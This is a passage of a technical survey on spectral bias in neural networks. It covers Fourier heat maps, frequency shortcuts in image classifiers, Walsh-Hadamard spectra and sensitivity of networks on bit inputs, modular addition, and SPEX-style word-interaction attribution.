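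Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested frequencies from 0 to 0.1. Their networks fitted the slowest waves almost immediately and never fitted the fastest within the 250 epochs of training. Several networks switched between these behaviours over a narrow range of frequencies. Three of the six networks failed to fit a wave of frequency 0.04. One of these was the smallest network, which showed the first signs of fitting only at around epoch 150.

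In absolute terms, these waves are slow. After rescaling, a typical CIFAR-10 image has a norm of about 55, and a wave of frequency 0.04 completes one cycle when the norm changes by 25. Yet networks with about 90% accuracy on photographs could not learn this slow function of a single number. This may be partly because the norm is hard to extract from an image, and the limit could be different for another kind of wave.

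Stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, delayed the learning of fast waves in all six networks. In one of them, it changed when the score dipped but hardly changed the minimum score. The whole curve is therefore more informative about learning speed than its minimum.

The method requires training a network from scratch for each frequency, and the altered labels make it impossible to study how the original training data shape the function. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues introduced their measurements along lines partly for these reasons. The method also measures which waves a network can learn when the labels contain them, and these may differ from the waves it learns from ordinary labels.

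### Waves along coarse and fine patterns

Replacing the norm with the image's position along a chosen pattern brings function frequency and image frequency into the same experiment. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues used

$$S(\mathbf X)=\alpha\left(1+\sin\left(2\pi f\langle\mathbf X,\mathbf F_k\rangle\right)\right),$$

where $\mathbf F_k$ is a pattern of diagonal stripes with unit length and image frequency $k$. They kept the function frequency at $f=0.038$ and varied only the fineness of the stripes. All six networks fitted the wave most readily when the stripes had a low but non-zero image frequency.

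Three explanations remain possible, and more than one could be true. The first is that the training set may sample a wave along coarse patterns more densely, because those patterns are common in natural images. Basri, Galun and colleagues showed that networks learn faster where data are dense. The second is that fine patterns have small amplitudes in natural images. The third is that convolutional networks are biased toward coarse patterns whatever the data.

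Rough numbers illustrate the second explanation. If the average brightness of an image varies half as much across the dataset as a single pixel does, positions along a uniform grey pattern have a standard deviation of about 28 units. At $f=0.038$, the wave then completes about four cycles over the middle 95% of the images. Along a pattern with a tenth of that spread, it completes less than half a cycle, so the network only has to learn a gentle slope or bend. Along a very fine pattern, nearly all images lie close to zero, and the wave hardly changes the labels. The easiest pattern could therefore be one with intermediate spread, which would explain why the best image frequency is low but not zero.

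The small spread also affects the score, because every image receives nearly the same smoothing along a very fine pattern. Even a perfect fit then scores about $-1.08$ with $\alpha=0.5$, the same as ignoring the wave. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues plot an "effective" noise fitting for this experiment, presumably to handle such differences. A cleaner test would rescale $f$ for each pattern so that the wave always completes the same number of cycles over the dataset. If coarse patterns were still easier to learn, the small amplitudes of fine patterns could not fully explain why.

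### Heat maps of image frequency

Most studies of classifiers and frequency leave the labels alone and alter the images. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, introduced the Fourier heat map, which is still in use. For each image frequency $(i,j)$, they construct a striped pattern $\mathbf U_{i,j}$ of unit length and test the network on

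$$\mathbf X+r\,v\,\mathbf U_{i,j},$$

where $v$ is the size of the change and $r$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$. They do this separately in each colour channel. The map shows the network's error rate at every $(i,j)$, usually with the coarsest patterns in the middle.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used $v=4$, which changes a typical pixel by an eighth of the brightness range. A normally trained network made many errors at all but the lowest image frequencies. Adding random noise to the training images made the network much more robust to fine patterns but less robust to the coarsest ones. So did adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it. The same trade-off appeared with realistic distortions. Under the most severe loss of contrast, which is a mostly low-frequency change, adversarial training reduced accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29%.

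In a heat map, $(i,j)$ specifies only a direction in image space, and the network is tested at just one distance on either side of each image. Finding how fast the output oscillates in that direction requires outputs at many distances, so the heat map is not a spectrum of the learned function. For example, if the function contains a wave that completes exactly one cycle over the distance $v$, the wave has the same value at the altered image as at the original and does not show up in the map.

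For a linear score $\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf x$, the change is $rv\,\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf U_{i,j}$, so its size is proportional to the Fourier coefficient of the weights, viewed as an image. The checkerboard score from the first section would therefore change only at the highest image frequency, and the fifty-cycle brightness score would change only at zero image frequency, even though the brightness score has the higher function frequency.

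Shrinking $v$ does not help. *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers* (2022) takes the two-dimensional Fourier transform of the gradient with respect to the input pixels. The result shows which patterns the network responds to most strongly near a given image. It measures the slope at that image, whereas function frequency depends on how the slope varies as the image changes.

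Image frequency is a limited guide even to robustness. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same typical strength as fog at each image frequency. The heat map showed better robustness to coarse patterns, but accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They drew each component of the noise independently, so much of the fog's difficulty probably comes from how its components combine.

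Researchers have recently applied these tests to larger models. *FastDINOv2* (2025) uses heat maps to study a faster way to train DINOv2, a transformer that learns from unlabelled images. The method, which starts training with coarse image content, greatly reduced errors at low-to-middle image frequencies but made the model more vulnerable at some middle-to-high frequencies.

*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) measures how well models that read both text and images detect faint patterns at each image frequency. In two versions of InternVL 3, noise harmed classification most at the frequencies where the model detected patterns best, even though it changed the pixels by the same amount in every frequency band. This is expected, because noise can change a model's answer only if it affects the model's internal signals.

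*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) compares CLIP's first-layer filters before and after adversarial fine-tuning. The filters shifted toward low image frequencies, and later attention patterns became less dependent on the input. This result also concerns image frequency, not how often the model's output oscillates.

### Frequency shortcuts

A classifier can sometimes recognise a class from a small set of image frequencies alone. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues call such a set a frequency shortcut in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023). They also question whether classifiers learn low image frequencies first.

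Researchers generated four synthetic datasets of 32 by 32 images, each with four classes, and divided the image frequencies into four bands. In each dataset, one class contained only one band. ResNet18 learned that class first in all four datasets, even when that band held the highest frequencies. They conclude that a classifier first learns whatever separates the classes best, whether its image frequency is low or high.

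This is consistent with spectral bias. The total energy in the highest band is a sum of squares, which grows smoothly as the fine detail gets stronger, so a network can use high image frequencies through a function of low frequency. The experiment is also weaker evidence for early use of fine detail than it seems. In the dataset with the highest band, the class the network learned first was the only one without low-frequency content, and the network could have recognised it by the absence of low frequencies.

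To find shortcuts in photographs, researchers removed one frequency at a time from all images of a class and recorded how much the network's loss rose. They then kept only the 5% of frequencies with the largest effect and tested the network on the filtered images. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, ResNet18 recognised 80% of zebras in the filtered images, compared with 96% in the originals. It also classified a picture of zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra with 99.84% confidence.

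A high recognition rate on filtered images can also mean that the class has become the network's default answer, so Wang and colleagues checked how often the network gave the same answer for images of other classes. With the zebra frequencies, the network called 12% of the other images zebras. A network trained on images with altered textures recognised 98% of filtered Siamese cats, but it also called 55% of the other filtered images Siamese cats. The zebra result is much better evidence that the network recognises something specific to the class.

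Testing frequencies one at a time misses groups that are useful only together. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) instead drew random groups of frequencies and gradually narrowed the search. On the ten-class subset, the frequencies their method found were enough to recognise 88% of airliners, compared with 8% for the older method's frequencies. The new method also cut the estimated computing time for all 1,000 ImageNet classes from 8,500 hours to 220.

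They found shortcuts in both convolutional networks and transformers. The strongest was for window screens, where ResNet18 recognised 94% of the filtered images but only 66% of the originals. Their main measure counts only correct recognitions, so this result could partly reflect a tendency to call any heavily filtered picture a window screen.

Classes with shortcuts did better than other classes on new photographs and on blurred or noisy ones, which largely keep their textures. They did worse on paintings, cartoons and other renditions, where the textures are different or missing.

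Shortcuts can also reduce accuracy on ordinary test images. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied images in which fine texture matters more than shape, such as tissue samples, fabrics and ground surfaces. They removed the lowest frequencies from the training and test images and trained new networks. Accuracy rose by up to 10%, compared with 0.6% on CIFAR-10. They conclude that the original networks had relied on shading and other background features even though the finer detail was more informative.

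The gain may instead come from rescaling. After removing the low frequencies, the researchers rescaled the images using the new mean and standard deviation of the training set. Low frequencies make up most of the variation in an image, so this amplified the fine detail that remained. The networks might have learned better simply because the useful patterns had larger amplitudes, as in the second explanation for the directed waves. Amplifying the fine detail without removing the coarse content would separate the two possibilities.

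The effect was smaller or absent in large pretrained models, where Şirin and colleagues trained only a final linear layer. On ground surfaces, removing low frequencies improved DINOv2's accuracy by up to 1.5%. The accuracy of the larger DINOv3 stayed level at first and then declined, while CLIP's fell sharply. These models had already learned their features from complete images, so their accuracy could fall because the filtered images were unfamiliar as well as because the models depended on low frequencies.

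### Can a preference for some image frequencies explain generalisation?

If relying on the right image frequencies made networks generalise well, a measure of that reliance should predict accuracy on many kinds of new images. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested this on 48 ResNet-50 networks trained by different methods. They filtered images to keep only the lowest or highest 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the frequencies and divided each network's accuracy on the filtered images by its accuracy on the originals. They took the average ratio as the network's low-frequency or high-frequency bias.

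Across all the networks, low-frequency bias correlated only with resistance to adversarial attacks. High-frequency bias correlated positively with accuracy on ordinary, corrupted and stylised images, but negatively with resistance to attacks. Accuracy levelled off or fell once the high-frequency bias passed a certain point. Even the network with the strongest high-frequency bias recognised only 9% of the high-frequency images on average. Gavrikov and Keuper also tested a preference for shape over texture and the range of image frequencies in which noise disrupts recognition, and found that no single bias tracked every kind of generalisation.

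Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, studied networks trained to align their internal signals with recordings from the human visual cortex, which makes them more resistant to adversarial attacks. For each network, they ran an attack that searches for the most damaging change to an image within a fixed size limit. They took the Fourier transform of the changes that fooled the network, and treated the frequencies with the most power as those the network relied on. The share of power between 28 and 56 cycles per image, a band that people depend on to recognise objects, had a rank correlation of 0.98 with robustness. This stronger correlation led to a direct test of cause and effect.

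They then trained other networks to rely on this band by scrambling the rest of the spectrum in 30% or 50% of the training images. This did not improve robustness, and in some cases reduced it. Training networks to rely on the lowest frequencies improved robustness modestly, although it shifted their reliance much further than alignment with the brain had. The aligned networks' frequency preference therefore seems to be mostly a by-product of whatever makes them robust.

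## What can Fourier analysis show when inputs are bits, tokens or whole numbers?

A function of ten bits has only 1,024 possible inputs, so one can evaluate a network on all of them and compute its spectrum exactly. This avoids aliasing, which comes from gaps between sample points, and leakage, which comes from the ends of the sampled range. The analysis needs a different kind of wave, though, because a bit cannot vary smoothly.

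### Waves made of bits

Write each bit as $+1$ or $-1$. The waves are the products of subsets of the bits, such as $x_2$, $x_1x_3$ or $x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}$, together with the constant 1. The Walsh-Hadamard transform expresses any function of $n$ bits as a sum of these products:

$$f(\mathbf x)=\sum_{S}\hat f(S)\prod_{i\in S}x_i,\qquad \hat f(S)=\frac1{2^n}\sum_{\mathbf x}f(\mathbf x)\prod_{i\in S}x_i.$$

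Here $S$ runs over all $2^n$ subsets of the bits. The degree is the number of bits in $S$, and it plays the role of frequency. Flipping one bit reverses the sign of every product that contains it, so a product of many bits changes sign under most one-bit changes to the input. Parseval's theorem still holds, with the mean taken over all $2^n$ inputs.

The majority vote of three bits is a small example:

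$$\mathrm{Maj}(x_1,x_2,x_3)=\tfrac12(x_1+x_2+x_3)-\tfrac12x_1x_2x_3.$$

The four squared coefficients are each $\tfrac14$, so three quarters of the function's variance lies at degree 1 and one quarter at degree 3.

Degree is closely related to ordinary frequency. For $x=\pm1$, the wave $e^{-2\pi ix/4}$ equals $-ix$. So if a wave's frequency vector has the entry $\tfrac14$ for every bit in $S$ and 0 elsewhere, the wave equals the product of the bits in $S$, up to a constant factor. That vector has length $\tfrac14\sqrt{|S|}$, so sorting the products by degree is the same as sorting these waves by frequency.

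For a function that only takes the values $\pm1$, the spectrum also gives the average sensitivity, which is the number of single-bit flips that change the output, averaged over all inputs:

$$\text{average sensitivity}=\sum_S|S|\,\hat f(S)^2.$$

For majority this is $\tfrac34\cdot1+\tfrac14\cdot3=1.5$. Counting gives the same answer. Six of the eight inputs are split votes, where two of the three possible flips change the outcome. The other two are unanimous, and no single flip changes their outcome, so the average is $\tfrac68\cdot2=1.5$.

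### Learning parity from 200 examples

The parity function of ten bits is their product, $x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}$. It has one nonzero Fourier coefficient, at the highest possible degree. Xu and colleagues used it as a target that a network biased toward low frequencies should get wrong. They trained a tanh network with hidden layers of 500 and 100 units on 200 randomly chosen inputs, then examined its output on all 1,024 possible inputs.

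They used the ordinary Fourier sum over the inputs instead of the Walsh-Hadamard transform. If every entry of the frequency vector equals $k$, parity's coefficient has size $|\sin2\pi k|^{10}$, which is 1 at $k=0.25$ but only 0.000008 at $k=0.05$. When the sum covers only 200 random inputs, its positive and negative terms cancel less exactly, and its typical size at $k=0.05$ is about $1/\sqrt{200}$, or 0.07. The low frequencies in the training labels therefore appear thousands of times stronger than those in parity itself.

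The network fitted the training points, but over all inputs its spectrum differed from parity's at almost every frequency. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the network fitting the false low frequencies first, which left little training error for the true high frequency to reduce.

This is possible because ten bits have 386 products of degree 4 or less, which is more than the 200 training points. Some combination of these products almost certainly reproduces every label exactly, without using the product of all ten bits. A learner that considered only single products could still find the right answer from this training set, since it would need just ten suitable examples.

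Poor generalisation on parity wouldn't by itself show that the network is biased towards low frequencies, because the flat-spectrum network that Teney and colleagues built would presumably fail on parity too. A more convincing test needs a target with both low-degree and high-degree terms, to show which the network learns.

### Exact spectra during training

Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2023) ran such a test in *A Scalable Walsh-Hadamard Regularizer to Overcome the Low-degree Spectral Bias*. Each target function took ten bits as input and summed five products of those bits, one of each degree from 1 to 5, all with the same amplitude. They trained a five-layer fully connected network on 200 random inputs and computed its complete spectrum after every pass through the data. They did 125 runs, using five targets, five training sets per target and five random seeds per training set.

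The network learned the low-degree products first and never learned the high-degree ones. It also learned many low-degree products that the target does not contain, which an experimenter tracking only the five correct products would have missed. At degrees 2 and 3 the error fell for a while and then rose, although the network's total power at those degrees kept growing.

Theory predicts part of this order. As Gorji and colleagues recount, Yang and Salman showed in 2020 that when the inputs are all the strings of $n$ bits, every product of bits is an eigenfunction of a fully connected network's neural tangent kernel. The kernel depends only on how many bits two inputs share, so all products of the same degree have the same eigenvalue. The eigenvalues never increase from degree 0 to 2 to 4, or from 1 to 3 to 5. The theorem gives no rate of decrease. It also doesn't compare even degrees with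 odd ones, so a network could in principle learn degree 3 before degree 2.

To counteract the bias, Gorji and colleagues added a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of all the coefficients. This favours functions with few coefficients, whatever their degree. Computing the penalty exactly requires all $2^n$ outputs at every training step, which is infeasible beyond about 20 bits. Their method, HashWH, deliberately uses aliasing to avoid this. It evaluates the network on a random set of $2^b$ inputs, chosen so that each coefficient of the transform on that set is a sum of coefficients of the full transform. With ten bits and $b=7$, it sorts the 1,024 coefficients into 128 groups of eight and penalises the absolute value of each group's sum. Two large coefficients with opposite signs could cancel within a group, so the method draws new groups at every step.

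With this penalty the network learned more of the high-degree products and fewer false ones. On larger synthetic problems, with 25, 50 or 100 bits, it predicted better than the unpenalised network at every training-set size. The synthetic targets suit the method because they were built to have few coefficients. The results on three datasets about mutated proteins and one about graphics processor settings are stronger evidence. There the penalised network beat standard networks and decision-tree methods in almost every comparison, though sometimes by smaller margins.

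Biologists had measured all 8,192 variants in one 13-bit protein dataset, so the spectrum of the real target is known. Among its 100 largest coefficients, degrees 3 and 4 had about as much power as degree 1. Gorji and colleagues also fitted a function with few coefficients to two of the datasets, then deleted its terms. Deleting the smallest coefficients first harmed predictions less than deleting the highest degrees first. They take this as evidence that a preference for low degree does not improve generalisation.

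That conclusion goes too far. They acknowledge that Parseval's theorem almost guarantees the result when the test inputs are spread evenly. When examples are few, the large coefficients aren't known in advance, so a preference for low degree could still be a good guess. The comparison does show that some of the large coefficients have high degree, so a network that cannot learn them will lose accuracy.

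### Sensitivity in transformers

Work on transformers mostly measures sensitivity instead of computing the whole spectrum. Sensitivity can be estimated for long inputs by flipping bits at random. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time. With weights drawn uniformly at random, transformers were far more likely than LSTMs to compute a function of very low sensitivity. With the starting weights used in practice, both had low sensitivity and the gap was smaller. Both also favoured low-sensitivity functions during training. Hahn and Rofin reached a similar conclusion about transformers in 2024.

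*Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues, 2025) extends Yang and Salman's kernel result to transformers with a simplified, linear form of attention. The ordering again holds only among even degrees and among odd degrees, not between the two groups.

A function can have low average sensitivity but high degree. The function that outputs 1 when all ten bits are 1, and $-1$ otherwise, has an average sensitivity of 0.02, because flipping a bit rarely changes its output. Yet its degree is 10, with a tiny coefficient on every product. Conversely, the function FIRST, which returns the first bit, has degree 1 but is sensitive at every input, because flipping that bit always changes the output. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights always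 has some input at which no single flip changes the output. The theory therefore predicts that transformers should be effectively unable to learn FIRST, but they do learn it at practical input lengths. A preference for low degree would favour FIRST.

Noise in the inputs can push networks further toward simple functions. If every bit has a 10% chance of being flipped, averaging a function's output over the noise shrinks a degree-1 coefficient to 80% of its original size and a degree-10 coefficient to 11%. The best prediction from noisy bits can therefore be simpler than the true function. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that transformers trained on noisy bits can fail to recover the true function because of their bias toward simple functions.

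For photographs and text, Vasudeva and colleagues added random noise to one image patch or one token instead of flipping a bit. They defined sensitivity as the share of these changes that alter the predicted class, and measured it on the training set.

| Trained on CIFAR-10 | Type | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---:|
| DenseNet-121 | convolutional | 0.3673 |
| ConvMixer | convolutional, reads patches | 0.0829 |
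| ResNet-18 | convolutional | 0.0827 |
| ViT-small | transformer | 0.0050 |
| ViT-simple | transformer | 0.0014 |

The networks had similar training accuracy. ConvMixer also divides the image into patches, so patches alone don't explain the transformers' low values. On paraphrase recognition, an LSTM had a sensitivity of 0.15 and a small transformer 0.002. Two large pretrained image models were much closer, with sensitivities of 0.034 for a convolutional network and 0.019 for a transformer.

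Vasudeva and colleagues tested whether low sensitivity might just mean that a model uses few of its tokens. They built artificial data that a model could classify perfectly from either a few rare tokens or many common ones. A single attention layer learned to use whichever set gave the less sensitive function, even when that was the larger set.

For functions of bits, sensitivity is a weighted sum over the Fourier spectrum. This identity fails for continuous inputs with added noise. For example, a linear score becomes more sensitive in this sense if many images lie close to its decision boundary, even though its frequencies don't change. The figures in the table are therefore good evidence that transformers resist noise in single patches, but little evidence of how often the output oscillates.

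### Addition that wraps around

Whole numbers can also have an exact spectrum. In addition modulo 113, a sum that reaches 113 starts again from 0, like hours on a clock. The network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 112 and must output the remainder $c$ when their sum is divided by 113. For each possible answer $c$, the network's logits on all $113^2=12{,}769$ input pairs form a square table, and we can apply the two-dimensional DFT to it. Both inputs wrap around from 112 to 0, so the table is periodic and there is no leakage.

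The correct answer has a flat spectrum. If $T_c(a,b)$ is 1 when $a+b$ leaves the remainder $c$ and 0 otherwise, its Fourier coefficients are

$$\hat T_c(u,v)=\begin{cases}\tfrac1{113}\,e^{-2\pi iuc/113}&\text{if }u=v,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

All 113 coefficients on the diagonal have the same size. A classifier does not need to reproduce them all, because it only has to give the right answer the highest logit. It can do that with

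$$\text{logit}_c(a,b)=\sum_{k\in K}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

where $K$ is a short list of frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct $c$. For fixed $c$ it is a wave over the table with frequency vector $(k,k)$, so the spectrum of the logits consists of a few isolated peaks on the diagonal.

A single frequency is enough in principle, but with $K=\{1\}$ the correct logit exceeds the next-largest logits by only 0.0015. With $K=\{1,10\}$, the smallest gap is 0.15, because wrong answers that score almost as high as the correct one at one frequency score clearly lower at the other. This is a reason for a trained network to use several frequencies, but not all 56 (frequencies $k$ and $-k$ give the same cosine).

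In 2023 Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned this task and found that its logits were concentrated on a few frequencies, which also appeared in its weights and activations.

The question of whether the network prefers low frequencies has no answer here, because relabelling the numbers can turn any non-zero frequency into any other. For example, multiplying every number by 10 and keeping the remainder modulo 113 only changes the labels, and sums remain correct because $10a+10b=10(a+b)$. A wave that had frequency 10 under the old labels has frequency 1 under the new ones, and a wave that had frequency 1 now has frequency 34, because $10\times34=340$ leaves the remainder 1.

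A transformer stores a separate trainable vector for each number. These vectors start out random, so they don't initially encode that 5 lies between 4 and 6. If the training pairs are also random, every non-zero frequency must be equally likely to appear in the trained network. Relabelling the numbers in a way that turns one non-zero frequency into another doesn't change how many frequencies the function has, so it is still meaningful to say that it has few.

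This argument requires the modulus to be prime and the network to receive the numbers as unordered labels. Modulo 12, for example, frequency 6 separates even numbers from odd ones, and no relabelling of this kind turns it into frequency 1. If the network received $a$ as a quantity, a fast wave over $a$ would also be a fast wave in its input.

Networks often learn modular addition by grokking, meaning they fit the training pairs early but start to answer new pairs correctly only much later. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on this task and tracked its sensitivity to small noise added to the vectors representing the numbers. Accuracy on new pairs stayed low from epoch 500 to epoch 9,800, but sensitivity fell steadily from epoch 3,000 onward. The network's function was evidently changing well before its accuracy on new pairs improved.

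Sensitivity rose briefly after the network learned the task. Vasudeva and colleagues suggest this happened because the network's first Fourier features were fragile. Their measurement can't confirm this, because it doesn't separate frequencies. Computing the spectrum of the logits would be a more direct check, and it requires only 12,769 evaluations each time.

### Which words matter together

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of many thousands, so evaluating the model on every possible text is infeasible. One can still get a function of $n$ bits by fixing a single text of $n$ words and letting each bit determine whether one word is kept or masked. The function's output is one number, such as the logit for "positive review". Its Walsh-Hadamard coefficients describe which words affect the output individually and which affect it in combination.

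An idealised sentiment model gives "Her acting never fails to impress" a high score if "never" and "fails" are both present or both masked, and a low score if only one remains. This score is the product of two bits, each written as +1 or −1. All its variance lies at degree 2, so any method that credits each word separately finds no effect.

A text of 1,000 words has $2^{1000}$ possible masks. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, assume that only a small number of coefficients are large and that those involve few words each. Under that assumption, their algorithm can locate the large coefficients without searching through all the combinations:

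1. Choose $2^8=256$ masks by a random linear rule and run the model on each. As in HashWH, every coefficient of this small transform is the sum of a group of true coefficients. If large coefficients are rare, most groups contain at most one.
2. Find out which words it involves. Switching one word's status in all 256 masks, from kept to masked or back, reverses the coefficient's sign if the word belongs to the combination. Testing 1,000 words this way would take 1,000 switches. SPEX switches groups of words instead, and takes the groups from an error-correcting code of the kind that protects digital messages. About 55 switches then identify any combination of up to five words, and the code can tolerate some wrong signs if the combination is smaller.
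3. Do the same for two more random rules. Whenever one of the three reveals a coefficient, subtract it from the groups that contain it in the others, which may leave another coefficient alone in its group. Repeat until nothing new turns up.

The procedure needs about 43,000 runs of the model for a text of 1,000 words. For a text of up to 14 words, trying every mask and computing the exact transform would take fewer runs.

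Kang and colleagues measured accuracy as $R^2$, the share of the variance over random masks that the recovered coefficients explain. They tested a small sentiment classifier on film reviews and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on HotpotQA and DROP, two sets of questions about passages. Where feasible, they also fitted functions of limited degree. Because the masks are drawn uniformly at random, these fits give a rough cumulative spectrum.

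| Text | Degree 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | SPEX |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | – | – | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | – | – | 0.63 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | – | – | – | 0.55 |

In short reviews, single words account for 84% of the variance. Combinations matter much more in HotpotQA, whose questions were designed to require facts from several sentences. For long texts, SPEX improves on single-word credits by only 0.07 to 0.12, and 29% to 45% of the variance remains unexplained. That remainder could consist of many small coefficients, in which case the function isn't as sparse as the method assumes, or of large ones that the algorithm missed, and the scores aren't enough to tell which.

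The choice of masks also matters. A random mask removes about half the words, and for a text of 1,000 words it almost never removes fewer than 400. An explanation can have a high $R^2$ on these masked texts and still poorly describe the model's behaviour on the intact text.

Removing the words that SPEX ranked highest changed the output more than removing those chosen by single-word methods, at least for long texts. Kang and colleagues also gave the Llama model an altered trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the people. The model answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, an irrelevant remark about not having stretched. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%.

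Tens of thousands of runs per text are too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by also assuming that a large coefficient on several words usually comes with large coefficients on subsets of those words. In two tasks, when a combination had one of the largest coefficients, so did more than 80% of the combinations formed by removing one word from it.

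ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and fits boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees and are good at building combinations one word at a time. It then calculates each tree's Walsh-Hadamard transform exactly from its branches. At a split on word $i$, half the sum of the two branches' coefficients gives the terms without that word, and half their difference gives the terms with it. About 200 coefficients were enough to keep nearly all the accuracy. ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs and cut total computing time by a factor of three for the small sentiment model and five for CLIP.

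The nested structure may reveal less about language models than it seems to, because any rule of the form "A and B and C" looks perfectly nested in this transform. If an output requires three words to be present together, that rule, written in products of bits, has eight coefficients of equal size, one for every subset of the three words. Butler and colleagues also took their evidence from functions that SPEX had recovered with an $R^2$ above 0.9, and these may be simpler than most.

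The trees do badly when the nesting is absent. Butler and colleagues simulated a function made of ten products of five bits each, with none of the smaller products, and the trees fit it less well. Parity is the extreme case. Splitting on any one of its bits leaves both halves evenly divided between $+1$ and $-1$, so a tree that chooses one split at a time has no basis for choosing the first one.

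## How can the spectrum of a high-dimensional function mislead?

For a 28 by 28 image, a grid with ten brightness values per pixel has $10^{784}$ points. Even this grid is coarse, resolving waves of no more than five cycles between black and white. According to Kiessling and Thor, the grid method takes on the order of $N^d\log N^d$ operations for $N$ points per axis and $d$ inputs. Nobody could store the result either, because there are as many coefficients as grid points. Every published spectrum of an image classifier therefore describes a substitute that researchers can compute and that behaves like the full transform in simple cases.

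A function of very many inputs is hard to measure, but it can still vary slowly. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that such a function can have a small Barron norm (the frequency-weighted integral $C_f$) if its frequencies are low. If a researcher knew that a network responded only to average brightness, a one-dimensional transform would be enough, but nobody knows this sort of thing about a trained classifier in advance.

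The exact formula for ReLU networks doesn't avoid the computational burden, because it sums over all of a network's linear regions, and their possible number grows exponentially with depth. Belis and colleagues describe the formula as allowing efficient estimation of the coefficients, but Rahaman and colleagues themselves call explicit coefficients "prohibitively expensive" for MNIST.

A single coefficient is easy to estimate by averaging $f(\mathbf x)\,e^{-2\pi i\mathbf k\cdot\mathbf x}$ over $n$ random images. The error is about $\sigma/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $f$, however many pixels the images have. A million images give an error of about $0.001\sigma$. But if the variance is spread evenly over more than a million frequency vectors, every coefficient is smaller than that error.

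Even the full transform could mislead, because nearly all of its domain consists of inputs that nobody uses. A picture with independent random pixels looks like television static, and in 95% of cases its average brightness lies within about 0.02 of one half. A function that switches from "night" to "day" at an average brightness of 0.3 is therefore constant on practically all static. Its full transform over the cube of possible images would show only frequency zero, even though the function separates dark photos from bright ones. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) raises the same objection for functions of bits, calling a network's output on a uniformly random input "practically useless" as a guide to its normal operation.

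### What the stand-ins measure

| Stand-in | Inputs used | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Projection (Xu and colleagues) | Images in the dataset | The learned function multiplied by the data density, along one direction |
| Filtering (Xu and colleagues) | Images in the dataset | The part of the output that survives averaging over nearby images, and the part that remains |
| Kernel eigenvectors (Rahaman and colleagues, Hong and colleagues) | Images in the dataset | The output's share in patterns ordered from slow to fast across the dataset |
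| Lines between images (Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) | Blends of two images | How class probabilities vary from one image to another |
| Local segments (Zhang and colleagues) | Points within 0.5 of an image, in a random direction | How logits vary very close to an image |
| Label waves (Rahaman and colleagues, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) | Images in the dataset, with altered labels | How readily a newly trained network fits a chosen wave |

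Belis and colleagues add the pairwise sum of Kiessling and Thor, which they present as a refinement for high-dimensional functions. Its computing time grows slowly with dimension, but it can become inaccurate. The sum weights each pair of points by a product of sinc factors, one per input coordinate. For standard normal data in 784 dimensions and a cutoff of 0.75 radians per unit, the weight of a typical pair of distinct points is over 70 orders of magnitude smaller than that of a point paired with itself. Almost all of the sum therefore comes from self-pairs, which carry no information about how the error varies from point to point. The problem would be milder for real images because they cluster, but the published tests of this sum were one-dimensional.

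*Fourier Features Let Agents Learn High Precision Policies with Imitation Learning* (2026), a paper about robots that learn from demonstrations, uses a more recent stand-in for function frequency. It splits the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input into waves over a graph that connects nearby parts of the input. Adding Fourier features to the input raised the network's response to patterns that vary quickly across the graph, even before training. The paper interprets this as confirmation that the features counteract spectral bias. But the method measures the slope at a given input, as pixel gradients do for image classifiers, not the frequency of the function.

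### One function with several spectra

Image files usually store a pixel's brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255. Let $n(\mathbf x)$ be the level of one chosen pixel, and consider

$$f(\mathbf x)=\cos(2\pi\,n(\mathbf x)).$$

On every stored image, $n$ is a whole number and $f$ equals 1. Projection, filtering and kernel eigenvectors use only stored images, so they all give the same result as they would for a constant function. Adding a wave of this form to the labels would change every label by the same amount, and a network could fit that change almost at once.

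Between images, $n$ takes fractional values and $f$ oscillates. On a line from an image with level 30 to one with level 90, $f$ completes 60 cycles. If the line has 64 points, that is 0.952 cycles per step, which aliasing makes look like 0.048. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues use a cutoff of 0.05, so the wave counts as low-frequency. On a line from level 30 to level 60, the same function completes 0.48 cycles per step, close to the highest frequency the points can resolve.

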